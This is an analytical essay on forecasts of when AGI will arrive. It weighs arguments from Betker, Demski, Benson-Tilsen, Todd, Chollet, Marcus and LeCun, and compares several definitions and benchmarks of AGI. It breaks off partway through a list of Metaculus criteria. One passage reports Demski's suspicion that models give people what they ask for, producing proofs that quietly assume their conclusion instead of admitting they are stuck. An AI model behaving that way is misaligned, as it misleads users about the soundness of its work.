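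He considered world models "basically solved". Models such as GPT-4o, which took in text, images and sound, were probably good enough already, and scale would make them more robust. Embodiment would take one to two years. Robots had begun to respond to abstract commands like "kick ball", and Betker had been walking around outside with GPT-4o watching through his phone's camera, asking it questions about what it saw. It was far from perfect but better than he expected a reader to assume. Deliberate reasoning would take two to three years. Researchers could work on reasoning and embodiment at the same time, and putting everything together would then take another one to two years. The total is therefore

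time to AGI = max(reasoning, embodiment) + integration

which gives max(2, 1) + 1 = 3 years at the short end and max(3, 2) + 2 = 5 years at the long end. Counting from June 2024, that is mid-2027 to mid-2029. Betker leaned towards three years for something that looked very like a generally intelligent robot, with a few more years of refinement before it would convince people like Marcus.

Betker claimed that AGI was near, but not quite that the hard problems were solved, since by his own account one of them was still open. He wrote that there was no well-known way to get deliberate reasoning, though he was confident that it was possible with existing networks and computing power.

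Arguably a second problem was open too. Betker thought that an agent could make its world model much more robust by reasoning about what it observed and learning from the result. This was his answer to Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who liked to say that AI had not yet matched a cat. Betker replied that an LLM lacks some things every cat knows but could learn them this way. He called the mechanism very important and said that it had not really appeared in AI yet. It is close to continual learning, and step 3 of the cycle seems to depend on it, but the schedule does not list it separately. Either Betker included it in the one to two years for integration, which would make that the most optimistic number in the post, or he thought an agent could manage without much of it.

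OpenAI released o1 three months later. It provided a usable version of reasoning, which had looked like the slowest part. The advance may have been smaller than it looked from outside. Altman has credited the initial ideas behind the reasoning breakthrough to Jakub Pachocki, Szymon Sidor and Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, so the ideas probably existed inside the company when Betker was writing, and Betker may have chosen the words "well known" carefully.

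If o1 had fully solved reasoning, the hardest item on Betker's list, in September 2024, two years ahead of his estimate, his total would have fallen by only one year, to between two and four years, or mid-2026 to mid-2028. Embodiment, at one to two years, would then have become the slowest part. But o1 had not clearly solved reasoning as Betker defined it. He wanted reasoning good enough to keep an agent coherent over long periods, while o1's best results were on problems that it could finish in a single session.

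Such schedules also depend on the list being complete. If there is a fourth part that nobody has noticed, the total is too small even if each estimate is good. Such a part would probably be found in integration, the item Betker wrote least about.

### Demski on changing the method

Abram Demski does not try to list the remaining parts. In the 2025 debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, he starts with the levels that successive models had reached:

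| Model | Released | Rough level | Months since the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | Elementary school | – |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Middle school | 8 |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | High school | 16 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Undergraduate, in every subject | 33 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | Graduate school, in every subject | 12 |

Demski thought it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. Amodei extrapolated in much the same way in November 2024, from high-school student to undergraduate to PhD. Demski knew that the comparison was loose, since GPT-4 did very well on the maths part of the SAT but still made mistakes in basic arithmetic. The gaps between the table's rows also vary by a factor of four, so the table is little help with dates even if the levels are right.

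Benson-Tilsen replied that it would be no coincidence, because the models learn from text that people wrote and should be expected to run out of things to imitate at human level. Demski agreed that this defeats the argument as first written. Amodei's version has the same weakness if it relies on the curve alone.

Demski's better argument rests on the two changes of training method, each of which raised the limit on what a model could learn. o1 persuaded him to expect more such changes. The argument works only if a third change is about as easy to find as the first two. Two cases are little evidence for that, and researchers had worked on reinforcement learning for decades before they applied it to LLMs, so some of what looks like quick invention may have drawn on an existing stock of ideas. That stock could be large, but nobody knows its size.

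Demski also described how high the limits on LLMs might be. An LLM that remembers most of what people have written, and can reason from it step by step without error, could reach every conclusion that follows from existing knowledge. Demski calls this the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, and thinks an LLM that reached it would answer experts' questions better than the experts do. The "inductive closure" adds whatever one can infer from patterns in the evidence. As an example of such inference, he cites an experiment in which researchers trained an LLM only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed computer function. The model could sometimes write the function's code, which it had never seen.

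These are descriptions of where a method could end up, and Demski doesn't claim that LLMs were close. In his experience, they explained category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, as well as a textbook, but made basic mistakes when he asked for something slightly unusual. When he asked for a proof of a new theorem, the model's proof often assumed the conclusion, and newer models only made this error harder to spot. He suspected that training caused the problem, because it rewards a model for giving people what they ask for and seldom for reporting that it is stuck. If so, better training would fix it. He had not tried the category theory questions on reasoning models, so this was a guess.

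Demski gave two reasons for doubting that anything deeper was wrong. Larger models generally learn more from the same data. And in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly as much text as a person encounters, researchers had matched GPT-2 by adjusting the network and training on the text more times. This is some evidence that poor sample efficiency isn't a fixed property of neural networks. But GPT-2 was a 2019 model that Demski puts at middle-school level, and the result doesn't show that the same adjustments would work for a model at graduate level.

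Someone at the debate objected that Demski was only answering problems one at a time. Each time Benson-Tilsen named a shortcoming, Demski suggested a way round it, but at some point he should expect shortcomings that no one had thought of. Demski replied that a failure in capabilities research does little harm, unlike a failure in research on the safety of a superintelligence. Developers can keep trying, he argued, so they don't need a general theory that anticipates every problem.

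That's a good reason to expect eventual success if the obstacles are finite and people can recognise progress on each of them. It is a weaker reason to expect success by 2029, because retries take time. It is also in some tension with Demski's own belief that progress depends on exponentially growing investment, which can't continue beyond 2030 without something extreme happening. He therefore expects the yearly chance of success to fall sharply after that. Researchers can in principle keep retrying indefinitely, but they may be able to do so cheaply and rapidly for only a few more years.

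### Todd's four drivers

In a 2025 essay, Benjamin Todd, who has written about AGI since 2014, made the fullest case for AGI by 2030. By AGI he roughly meant AI that matches people at most knowledge work. He had noticed that company leaders became more confident over the winter. Demis Hassabis, for instance, shortened his estimate from "as soon as 10 years" to three to five years. Todd thought they were probably too optimistic, but that o3 had given them a real reason to change their minds. He based his argument on four drivers of progress.

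**Larger base models.** The computing power used in the biggest training runs had grown about fourfold a year, and better algorithms made each unit of it about three times as effective each year. Together, these increased "effective" computing power about twelvefold a year. GPT-4 used about 300,000 times as much effective computing power as GPT-2, and at the same rate developers could repeat that increase by around 2028.

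The reinforcement-learning stage that trained DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, to reason probably cost only about $1 million. A large laboratory could spend a thousand times as much. Training material need not run out, because each model's correct solutions can help train the next one.

Todd estimated that GPT-4o could think usefully for about a minute and o1 for the equivalent of an hour. He expected later models to be able to think for a month.

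**Better agents.** Developers give a reasoning model a memory and some tools, and let it work through a long series of steps. Small gains in reliability matter a great deal here. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes a 20-step task with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. At 99% per step, the figure is about 82%. (This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never notices and repairs one.)

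Todd then extended the trends. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had found that the length of tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, had grown from a few seconds in 2020 to almost an hour. If that trend continued, the length would reach several weeks by 2028. He also assumed that at least one new driver would appear within four years, since something comparable to reasoning models had come along every year or two. His case therefore did not rely only on the ideas of 2024, and it could succeed even if the ideas reading is false.

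The date comes from the limits on these trends. A $10 billion training run was affordable for the largest companies, but the next tenfold increase would cost hundreds of billions. Todd calculated that AI chips would use over 4% of American electricity by 2028, and a further tenfold increase would take that to 40%. New algorithms also become harder to find, so the research workforce has to keep growing. He concluded that either AI would become able to speed up its own development by around 2030 or progress would slow considerably. He put the odds at roughly 50:50, "though I can vary between 30% and 80% depending on the day".

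Todd thought the strongest objection was that AI might master clearly defined tasks but stay poor at long, vague ones that depend on a lot of context. Reinforcement learning has no quick way to check success on those tasks, and the training text seldom records how people do them. Most professional jobs involve many such tasks. If writing code is half of a software engineer's work, doing that half ten times faster makes the engineer only about 1.8 times as productive.

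Todd answered that METR's trend already showed progress on longer tasks, and that long tasks can usually be broken into short ones. The first point is only partly convincing, because METR used mainly software tasks with clear success criteria, and a two-week task of that sort may be easier for an AI than a two-day negotiation. As for the second, working out how to divide a vague task is often the part that requires an experienced person. Todd called this the central question of AI forecasting, which seems right.

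### Whether the remaining gaps close at the recent rate

De Freitas never gave a date for AGI. Everyone who did had to assume that further work would solve the remaining problems about as fast as it had solved the recent ones.

There was decent evidence for this view. LLMs overcame many of the weaknesses that critics named between 2019 and 2024. In 2022, for example, LeCun said that no text in the world explains the obvious fact that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He thought even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. Todd notes that GPT-4 got it right within a year.

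Still, the solved problems were not a random sample, because researchers prefer problems that they can measure and that look solvable in a few months. The problems left at the end of 2024 were more likely to lack a good benchmark and an obvious place to start. Fast progress on the solved problems is therefore weaker evidence about how quickly the rest will be solved. That progress also depended on computing power increasing fourfold each year, so developers could not count on keeping up the same pace.

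Demski weakens the assumption by arguing that AI does not have to close every gap if it can first speed up the people who are closing them. Laboratories were concentrating on programming and autonomous work, the skills that AI research uses most. As models took over the laborious parts, researchers would have more time to think, and the next change as large as human feedback or verifiable rewards would arrive sooner. LLMs could then remain uncreative and slow to learn for several more years without delaying AGI much. But this is right only if a shortage of programming and experiments is holding back the next important idea. Benson-Tilsen thinks that researchers have such ideas once in a career, if at all, and that ten times as much free time would not produce ten times as many.

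## The view that essential ideas were still missing

Benson-Tilsen's doubts predate his debate with Demski. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he used "AGI" to mean something that could affect the world as much as humanity has, and in the same way, by learning how to work things out and using what it learns to build powerful technology. An LLM that handled most office work would not qualify, so part of his disagreement with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig is only about what "AGI" means. He and Demski both have a very powerful system in mind, so they disagree about facts.

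Benson-Tilsen expects the first AGI to combine a number of significant ideas about intelligence. Some of these already exist, such as search, universal computation and gradient descent (the method that adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its errors). He thinks new ideas this significant come from a few exceptional thinkers, and that many depend on earlier ideas. Computing power may be growing fast, but the supply of such thinkers is growing much more slowly. This doesn't settle whether people already have enough ideas, but he thought they didn't, "though not super strongly".

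In 2023 he put the probability of AGI at 3–10% within 10 to 15 years, and at 40–45% in the 45 or so years after that. His median was around 2075. He spread the rest of the probability far beyond that, since civilisation might collapse or AGI might be extremely hard to build. He disliked giving numbers, partly because people copy one another's estimates, and said he had almost no idea how much more understanding AGI would take.

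For a proper model, he suggested starting from a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes the wait for several random events that have to happen one after another. If AGI needs k more ideas, and each takes m years on average once the previous one has arrived, then the probability of having them all within t years is

P = 1 − e^(−t/m) · Σ (t/m)^i / i!, summed from i = 0 to k − 1

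Benson-Tilsen gives no values for k or m, but a small disagreement about the number of missing ideas can lead to a very large one about the chance of having them all within a decade. If each idea takes ten years on average, that chance is 63% with one idea missing, 26% with two, 8% with three and 2% with four.

The rate at which new ideas arrive matters as much as the number needed. In the debate Demski agreed that AGI probably needs several more ideas, but he thought they would be easier to find, like human feedback and verifiable rewards, which came about two years apart. If three more ideas are needed and each takes two years on average, the probability that all three arrive within five years is about 46%, which is close to his estimate at the time. This calculation depends heavily on whether verifiable rewards should count as one of these ideas, and Benson-Tilsen thinks they shouldn't.

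### Bridges and blockers

Conjecture's staff thought six months of effort would overcome any obstacle to AGI they could think of. Benson-Tilsen, who had often heard arguments like this, replied that a bridge has to be designed to hold weight, and it isn't enough that nobody can see anything stopping it. Most computer programs never start improving themselves without limit, and nobody thinks an obstacle must be stopping them.

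He allows some exceptions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected AGI within a few years, pointed out that farmers bred better animals for centuries without understanding what went on inside them. Benson-Tilsen accepts this, but says that breeders choose among animals that evolution has already made to work, while a neural network begins with nothing comparable. He would expect AGI considerably sooner if researchers could tinker with copies of whole human brains.

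That point applies better to an untrained network than to an LLM. A trained LLM contains a great deal that people have already worked out, and developers who tune it are partly selecting among abilities it has, which is at least a little like breeding. Whether it is enough like breeding depends on what people write down.

Another version of the argument is that so many people are trying to build AGI that somebody will find whatever is missing. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is a reasonable basis for forecasting that AGI is near, but that people misuse it as evidence that the understanding already exists. They conclude that no more ideas are needed because somebody would work out any that were, which he calls an accounting mistake.

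Demski replies that the bridge comparison seems to prove too much. Steel doesn't form a bridge by accident, but that doesn't show that bridges are always a long way off, and they become much more likely once people set out to build one. Benson-Tilsen agrees that builders make a difference, but argues that anyone who predicts a bridge within a few years should know roughly what it takes to build one, and should preferably have seen the main parts work.

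I think Demski is right about a limited point. The comparison shows that failing to think of an obstacle is a poor reason for confidence, but it doesn't show that AGI is far away. No event could refute the point, because it is about whether one claim follows from another.

### "We just need X"

Other people each named only one thing that was missing. Benson-Tilsen's examples include memory, continual learning, self-play and AI that does AI research. In self-play, a program trains against copies of itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did to master chess and Go. This gives it endless practice that gets harder as it improves. Human intelligence also evolved through something like self-play, since animals competed with other animals. So one might think that researchers already have most of what they need.

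Benson-Tilsen argues that competition among animals and children's play contain far more structure than a board game against a copy of oneself. All of these can be called "self-play", but a method can fit that description without being among the most powerful forms of self-play. Similarly, if a laboratory publishes a paper on "memory", people will be tempted to cross memory off the list of missing ideas, even though the method it describes may do very little of what they had imagined.

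He treats computing power in a similar way. The computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that general methods which exploit more computation beat attempts to write human knowledge into a program. Somebody still has to find those general methods, though some people take the lesson to mean that only computation matters. He also doesn't expect much soon from rerunning evolution on a large enough computer. He thinks the first attempts would produce almost nothing, and that shortcuts to make them feasible might remove the part of the search that mattered.

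The best answer to Benson-Tilsen's warning is that a weak version of an idea can get stronger. Step-by-step reasoning began as a trick that users put in their prompts, and then developers trained o1 to do it. AGI also may not need the most powerful form of memory or self-play, only a good enough one. Demski goes further and says that doing a method well has mattered more in AI than choosing the right method. Benson-Tilsen can always call the latest version too weak, so his warning would be easier to test if he said beforehand which version of memory, for example, would satisfy him.

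### The missing update

When an LLM does something unexpectedly clever, people conclude that it is more intelligent than they thought. Benson-Tilsen agrees that they should, but argues that they should also conclude that the task needed less general intelligence than they thought. He complains that people usually leave out this second conclusion, which he calls the "missing update".

Demski tested LLMs on category theory, a branch of mathematics. A person who explains it well can almost always recognise the same structures in a new setting, change a definition and sense what would follow. Inferring these abilities from a good explanation fails with an LLM, as the same kind of inference did with the bar exam. Benson-Tilsen attributes this to developers optimising LLMs for tasks that are short, easy to score and plentiful in the data. The signs of deeper understanding tend to take a long time,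 are hard to score and leave few records. Benson-Tilsen suspects that LLMs impress people more than image generators do partly because people were used to computers making intricate pictures but not intricate text.

Demski partly agreed. In 2016 he had privately guessed that language would come first if deep learning led to AGI, but he was still surprised that models became so fluent with so little of what he would call understanding. He thought that fluency may need less intelligence than he had assumed, or that LLMs may be like the first aeroplanes, which worked badly for a while but were the right kind of machine. He took both explanations seriously, which is partly why he had a short timeline and a long one instead of a single smooth estimate.

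He also worried about a "god of the gaps", in which "creativity" comes to mean whatever AI can't do yet. This is a real danger with the missing update, because it can be applied to any success and so no success can refute it. But the argument should weaken as one system succeeds at more tasks, because it becomes less likely that they all happened to need little intelligence. Benson-Tilsen's defence is that the tasks resemble one another. If they are all short, scorable and well documented, success at the thousandth adds little evidence to success at the first hundred.

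Benson-Tilsen and Demski also disagreed about how much more progress AI could make by training on human writing. Benson-Tilsen thought this training had given AI a single large boost that was now over, while Demski thought most of the benefit was still to come.

### Originating an idea and copying it

Benson-Tilsen thinks the important thing LLMs lack is the ability to gain ideas "originarily", which means having them arise in your own thinking rather than, for example, copying them. Someone who reinvents a known theorem without having seen it has originated it, even though it isn't new to the world. He thinks small children mostly learn this way, forming the concept of a chair largely by themselves before attaching the word "chair" to it, while LLMs get the concept from text in which people already use it.

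He takes this as the test of AGI because he uses the term to mean something that will transform the world by working things out, and such a system will reach problems where there is nothing to copy. He grants that a trained LLM can combine its concepts in new ways, within limits, but says it can't rebuild them to fit a new situation as people do.

Benson-Tilsen thinks an LLM is unlikely to learn how to originate ideas from its training text, because people publish the results of their thinking and leave out most of the process. A few mathematicians, such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, wrote about how they made discoveries. Nearly all the others omitted the false starts and the half-ideas they dropped after a few seconds, many of which they never noticed themselves.

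He also thought that training works on the wrong timescale. Evolution could favour a small genetic change that benefited a person only after twenty years, whereas AI training mostly rewards performance on single, far shorter tasks. He therefore expected AI to have an odd balance of abilities, with the easy gains made in every area.

Demski replied that LLMs are already slightly creative. He cited the experiment in which a model worked out an unnamed function from its inputs and outputs. Benson-Tilsen thought this showed only that a model can attach a label to elements it already has. Demski also expected reasoning models to go beyond memorised tactics. He argued that to keep improving at proofs, a model would eventually have to invent abstractions for the problem it was working on and write them into its chain of thought.

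When Demski pressed him for concrete predictions, Benson-Tilsen was reluctant, because he thinks people often ask for them to avoid engaging with an idea that is still vague. But he did repeat three things that LLMs probably wouldn't do in the next few years:

- come up with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find about as interesting and relevant as those of human mathematicians;
- do insightful science on their own;
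- match the LLMs of the time after training on 300 times less data.

He later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times less. He had in mind a training set about ten times as large as everything a well-read person has read by age 40.

These predictions are the most useful part of his case because they can be shown to be wrong. The prediction about unaided science is hard to defend after the proofs of famous conjectures in 2026, at least if mathematics counts as science. The prediction about concepts is harder to judge, since a proof can settle an old question with known tools. Aschieri makes this distinction in a July 2026 essay, *WHAT IS CREATIVITY?*, between "analytic" intelligence, which modifies known concepts, and "synthetic" intelligence, which creates new ones that are worth having in their own right. Aschieri thinks the leading models have abundant analytic intelligence.

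Demski replied directly to the prediction about data, which is the clearest of the three. He once believed that LLMs need so much text because their networks can't represent human concepts, so they memorise many cases where a person would learn one rule. The BabyLM results changed his mind. Benson-Tilsen objected that GPT-2, which the BabyLM entrants had matched, is much worse than current models. Demski answered that the entrants had small budgets, so a larger effort might reach GPT-4's level.

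More recently, Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* described a small network of the same kind that LLMs use. It learned from only about 1,000 coloured-grid puzzles, with no pre-training on text, and solved 44% of the test puzzles. This result is encouraging for Demski, although coloured grids are a much narrower domain than language.

Demski also replied that current LLMs might do well on textbook examples and badly on anything else because they are too small. He compared them to a parrot that has heard the whole internet but has a small brain. If size is the cause, the weakness could fade as models grow, without any new idea.

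Yet Demski gave superintelligence no more than a 10% chance by July 2030 if nothing changed before then except the size of training runs. By the end of the exchange, he had also lowered his overall estimate for 2030 from about 50% to about 30%. Benson-Tilsen still gave the leading companies' existing line of work less than a 4% chance of leading to AGI by then. Both thought essential ideas were probably still missing, but they disagreed about how long those ideas would take to find.

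Demski's best argument is that the labour of trying out ideas has held AI back more than a shortage of them. A professor's design for a thinking machine might take generations of graduate students 30 years to build. An AI that could find, combine and program ideas people have already published might therefore speed up progress enormously, even if it never had an original idea.

### Chollet on learning new skills

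François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles and co-founded ARC Prize, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He judges a system by how well it copes with unfamiliar tasks, given its prior knowledge and how much practice it has had. He doesn't count skill alone as intelligence, because a developer can produce it with training data or build it in. By his definition, a program that beats everybody at chess but can't learn draughts has very little intelligence.

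ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in 2026, turns part of this definition into a score. The player enters a simple video game with no instructions and has to discover the goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. An AI that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1%, so trying everything is a bad strategy.

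Chollet says that a true AGI shouldn't need people to prepare it for each task. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 hand-made software for a game they already knew, and the model scored 97.1%. It scored 0% on an unfamiliar game. Nearly all the intelligence behind the high score had come from whoever wrote the software.

Learning efficiency matters less than Chollet thinks in fields such as chess or programming, where experience is easy to generate. If a developer can give a model a million lessons overnight, an employer has little reason to care that a person would have needed ten. This argument is much weaker for a job at a new company, where the lessons don't exist until somebody starts work.

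Chollet has made both testable and untestable claims. He once said that OpenAI had set AGI back by five to ten years, which nobody can check because we can't see what researchers would have done otherwise. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) connects this remark with the industry's excessive attention to LLMs. But when the leading models were scoring below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, he said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI (Semafor, *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*). By November 2026, ARC Prize listed models from three companies above 97%.

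This was therefore real progress by his own standard. It is less clear how much it shows about intelligence in his full sense, because the formula counts moves in the game but not the reasoning between them or the enormous amount of training beforehand, whereas his definition takes prior experience into account.

### Marcus and LeCun on symbols and the world

Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from July 2026, describes researchers who doubt that scaling is enough. Some blame the structure of LLMs, and others blame the way they learn. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and thinks the field has returned to an "age of research". The article itself concludes that scaling still works very well and that the case against it is mostly a hunch.

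Marcus blames the models' structure and favours hybrid systems, in which neural networks recognise patterns while symbols and rules help with planning and reasoning. His favourite evidence comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a stack of discs from one peg to another. One short procedure solves it for any number of discs. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that LLMs solved it with few discs but failed with more, which suggests that they hadn't learned the procedure.

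In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus cites a 2026 Tufts University experiment on models that control robots. A hybrid of a neural network and a symbolic planner succeeded at a three-block task 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural model. On a four-block version, which none of the models had practised, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the other models failed completely.

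Demski expects LLMs to overcome many weaknesses of this kind by using tools, such as the calculators they already use to multiply long numbers. A model that can write and run a program doesn't have to carry out every step itself. Tools help less when the hard part is working out which program to write.

A development in September 2026 was more awkward for Marcus. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing down the mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to keep track of the game. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this "extraordinarily vindicating", since he had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade.

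Marcus deserves some credit for saying that symbols matter. But he had also said that engineers would need to add them, while de Freitas, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had said that large networks would learn to create and use them without help. That disagreement bears on whether essential ideas were missing. If Astra learned its shorthand in training, the other three were right about it, and if OpenAI built in special machinery, Marcus was. He complained, fairly, that outsiders didn't know how the system worked.

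Marcus doubted that the skill would prove robust in open-ended work, and pointed to a bet on ten tasks that he had made with Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. As far as he knew in September, no AI had done any of them. The bet can be tested, unlike his general charge that LLMs are "flawed imitators", which R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes from one of his lectures.

Yann LeCun objects that LLMs have no adequate model of the physical world and keep no lasting memory of what happens to them. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded a company, AMI, to build systems that predict the consequences of actions. In 2026 he conceded that LLMs were becoming very good at writing code, but said that this was "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

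Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble* gives two more of LeCun's arguments. One is that LLMs write one token at a time, so errors pile up, as they do for an agent on a 20-step task. But this assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. A reasoning model can notice one and go back, and o1 did better when it had longer to think, whereas it should have done worse if its errors were piling up.

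LeCun's other argument is that a teenager learns the basics of driving in about 20 hours, while an AI needs millions of simulated miles. He repeated the comparison in Seoul in October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese news report. There he said LLMs succeed in mathematics and programming because these fields involve predictable sequences, unlike most of the real world. This explanation seems fitted to the results after the fact, since hardly anybody would have called the proof of a famous conjecture predictable before a model found it.

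Astra's notes on its games also count as a world model, though of a small and orderly world. Earlier LLMs had failed at this, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists "True Local Effect, False World Model" among their common failures. So LeCun's claim is no longer plausible if it means that LLMs can't form world models at all. It remains plausible for everyday situations involving things like wet roads, loose cables or children, where the rules are harder to write down.

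LeCun has already been wrong about one clear prediction, the one about the object on the moving table. His current prediction, that the next breakthrough won't come from LLMs, is harder to disprove because he can decide what counts as a breakthrough. The driving comparison is a better test. If an LLM-based system learned to drive an unfamiliar kind of vehicle on real roads after 20 hours of practice, he would have to give up a large part of his case.

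## How the definition of AGI changes the answer

Benson-Tilsen's threshold for AGI is far higher than Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's, and the term has been vague enough for both from the start. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 article on military technology, which hardly anyone noticed, for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and are useful in almost any industrial or military operation. According to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Shane Legg proposed the same name a few years later, when a group of researchers needed a book title, and they heard about Gubrud's article only around 2005. Legg meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. He didn't say which tasks or which people, and most later definitions try to specify one or the other.

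### DeepMind's levels

Legg returned to the problem in 2023 with colleagues at Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, went through nine existing definitions and proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. They first ask whether a system is narrow or general. Then they compare its performance with that of people:

| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks | General systems in 2023 |
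|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | None |

From level 2 up, models are compared only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a model's English prose is judged against that of fluent writers. The models of 2023 already wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but they were still at the Emerging level in mathematics and factual accuracy. A system must reach a level on most tasks to receive that rating overall, so they were rated Emerging.

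On this scale, a system must be able to learn new tasks and to ask a person for help when it needs it. How it works inside and whether it can move about don't matter. It counts as soon as it can do the tasks, even if the law or its developer's caution keeps it off the market.

Morris and colleagues then placed other people's definitions on the scale. They rated Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's as Emerging and Legg's as Competent, and thought OpenAI's best fitted Exceptional. So someone who said in 2023 that AGI existed and someone who said it was nowhere near could both be right, because their definitions could be three levels apart.

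The scale is better for sorting out arguments than for measuring anything. To show that a system is Competent, you would need a list of cognitive tasks and a sample of skilled adults for each one. Morris and colleagues didn't supply these, and they call their placement of systems approximate.

### Ten abilities with ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, the paper scores AI on ten broad abilities chosen from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of intelligence, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on human ability tests. Each ability is worth ten points, so a score of 100% means AGI.

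| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems, planning, adapting to feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information in mind | 2 | 4 |
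| Long-term memory storage | Learning new information and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and creating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more. At that rate scores would reach 100% in early 2029, but this is a poor forecast because long-term memory storage didn't improve at all. A model could score 90% by getting full marks on everything else and still retain nothing from one day to the next.

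The total also depends on the weights. If long-term memory storage counted for half the score and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-4 would get 15% and GPT-5 about 32%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, which is reasonable, but GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't mean that developers have done 57% of the work. A theory about differences between people also may not be the right way to divide up a machine's abilities.

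Still, people with very different expectations put their names to this definition, including Marcus as well as Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, whose staff couldn't think of an obstacle that would survive six months of effort. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical skills and warn that the score doesn't directly predict how much work AI will automate.

### Definitions that start from work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that works largely by itself and does better than people at most economically valuable work. The charter doesn't specify which people. If the comparison is with the average worker in each job, the threshold is closer to DeepMind's Competent level than to Exceptional.

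Morris and colleagues liked that economic value can be measured, but they thought it might leave out parts of intelligence, such as emotional understanding. A capable system may also earn nothing for legal or social reasons. They weren't sure whether the charter includes manual work, but they took OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 as a sign that it doesn't.

According to Huxiu, OpenAI and Microsoft have replaced the AGI clause in their contract with a fixed term, and Brockman told reporters in September 2026 that AGI had become more of a concept for OpenAI's mission, even a spiritual one. These changes make it easier for OpenAI to announce AGI, but they also make the announcement less meaningful.

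Other definitions also limit the cost. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, ran an essay contest in 2023 that defined AGI as, roughly, AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at about human cost or less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it more exactly, as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

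A system that did an accountant's job for ten times an accountant's salary would fail the institute's definition because of its price, whereas DeepMind's scale ignores cost. The words "every" and "90%" in the institute's definition also matter, because a system that left out one occupation would fail.

The institute put this definition to its panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, and the median for superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) was 2047. People tend to quote 2050 without that condition. Once you include the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, AGI becomes more likely than not nearer to the late 2050s.

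### The two questions on Metaculus

The dates that people quote most often come from Metaculus, a forecasting website. It has had two questions on AGI since 2020, and each gives a date for four specific achievements. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) has the original text of the easier question. A single system must:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. The Loebner Prize was a contest in which judges exchanged messages with people and programs and tried to tell which was which. Metaculus's administrators take the criterion to mean an adversarial test by reasonably well-informed judges;
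- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, "it" is the trophy;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the exam pages;
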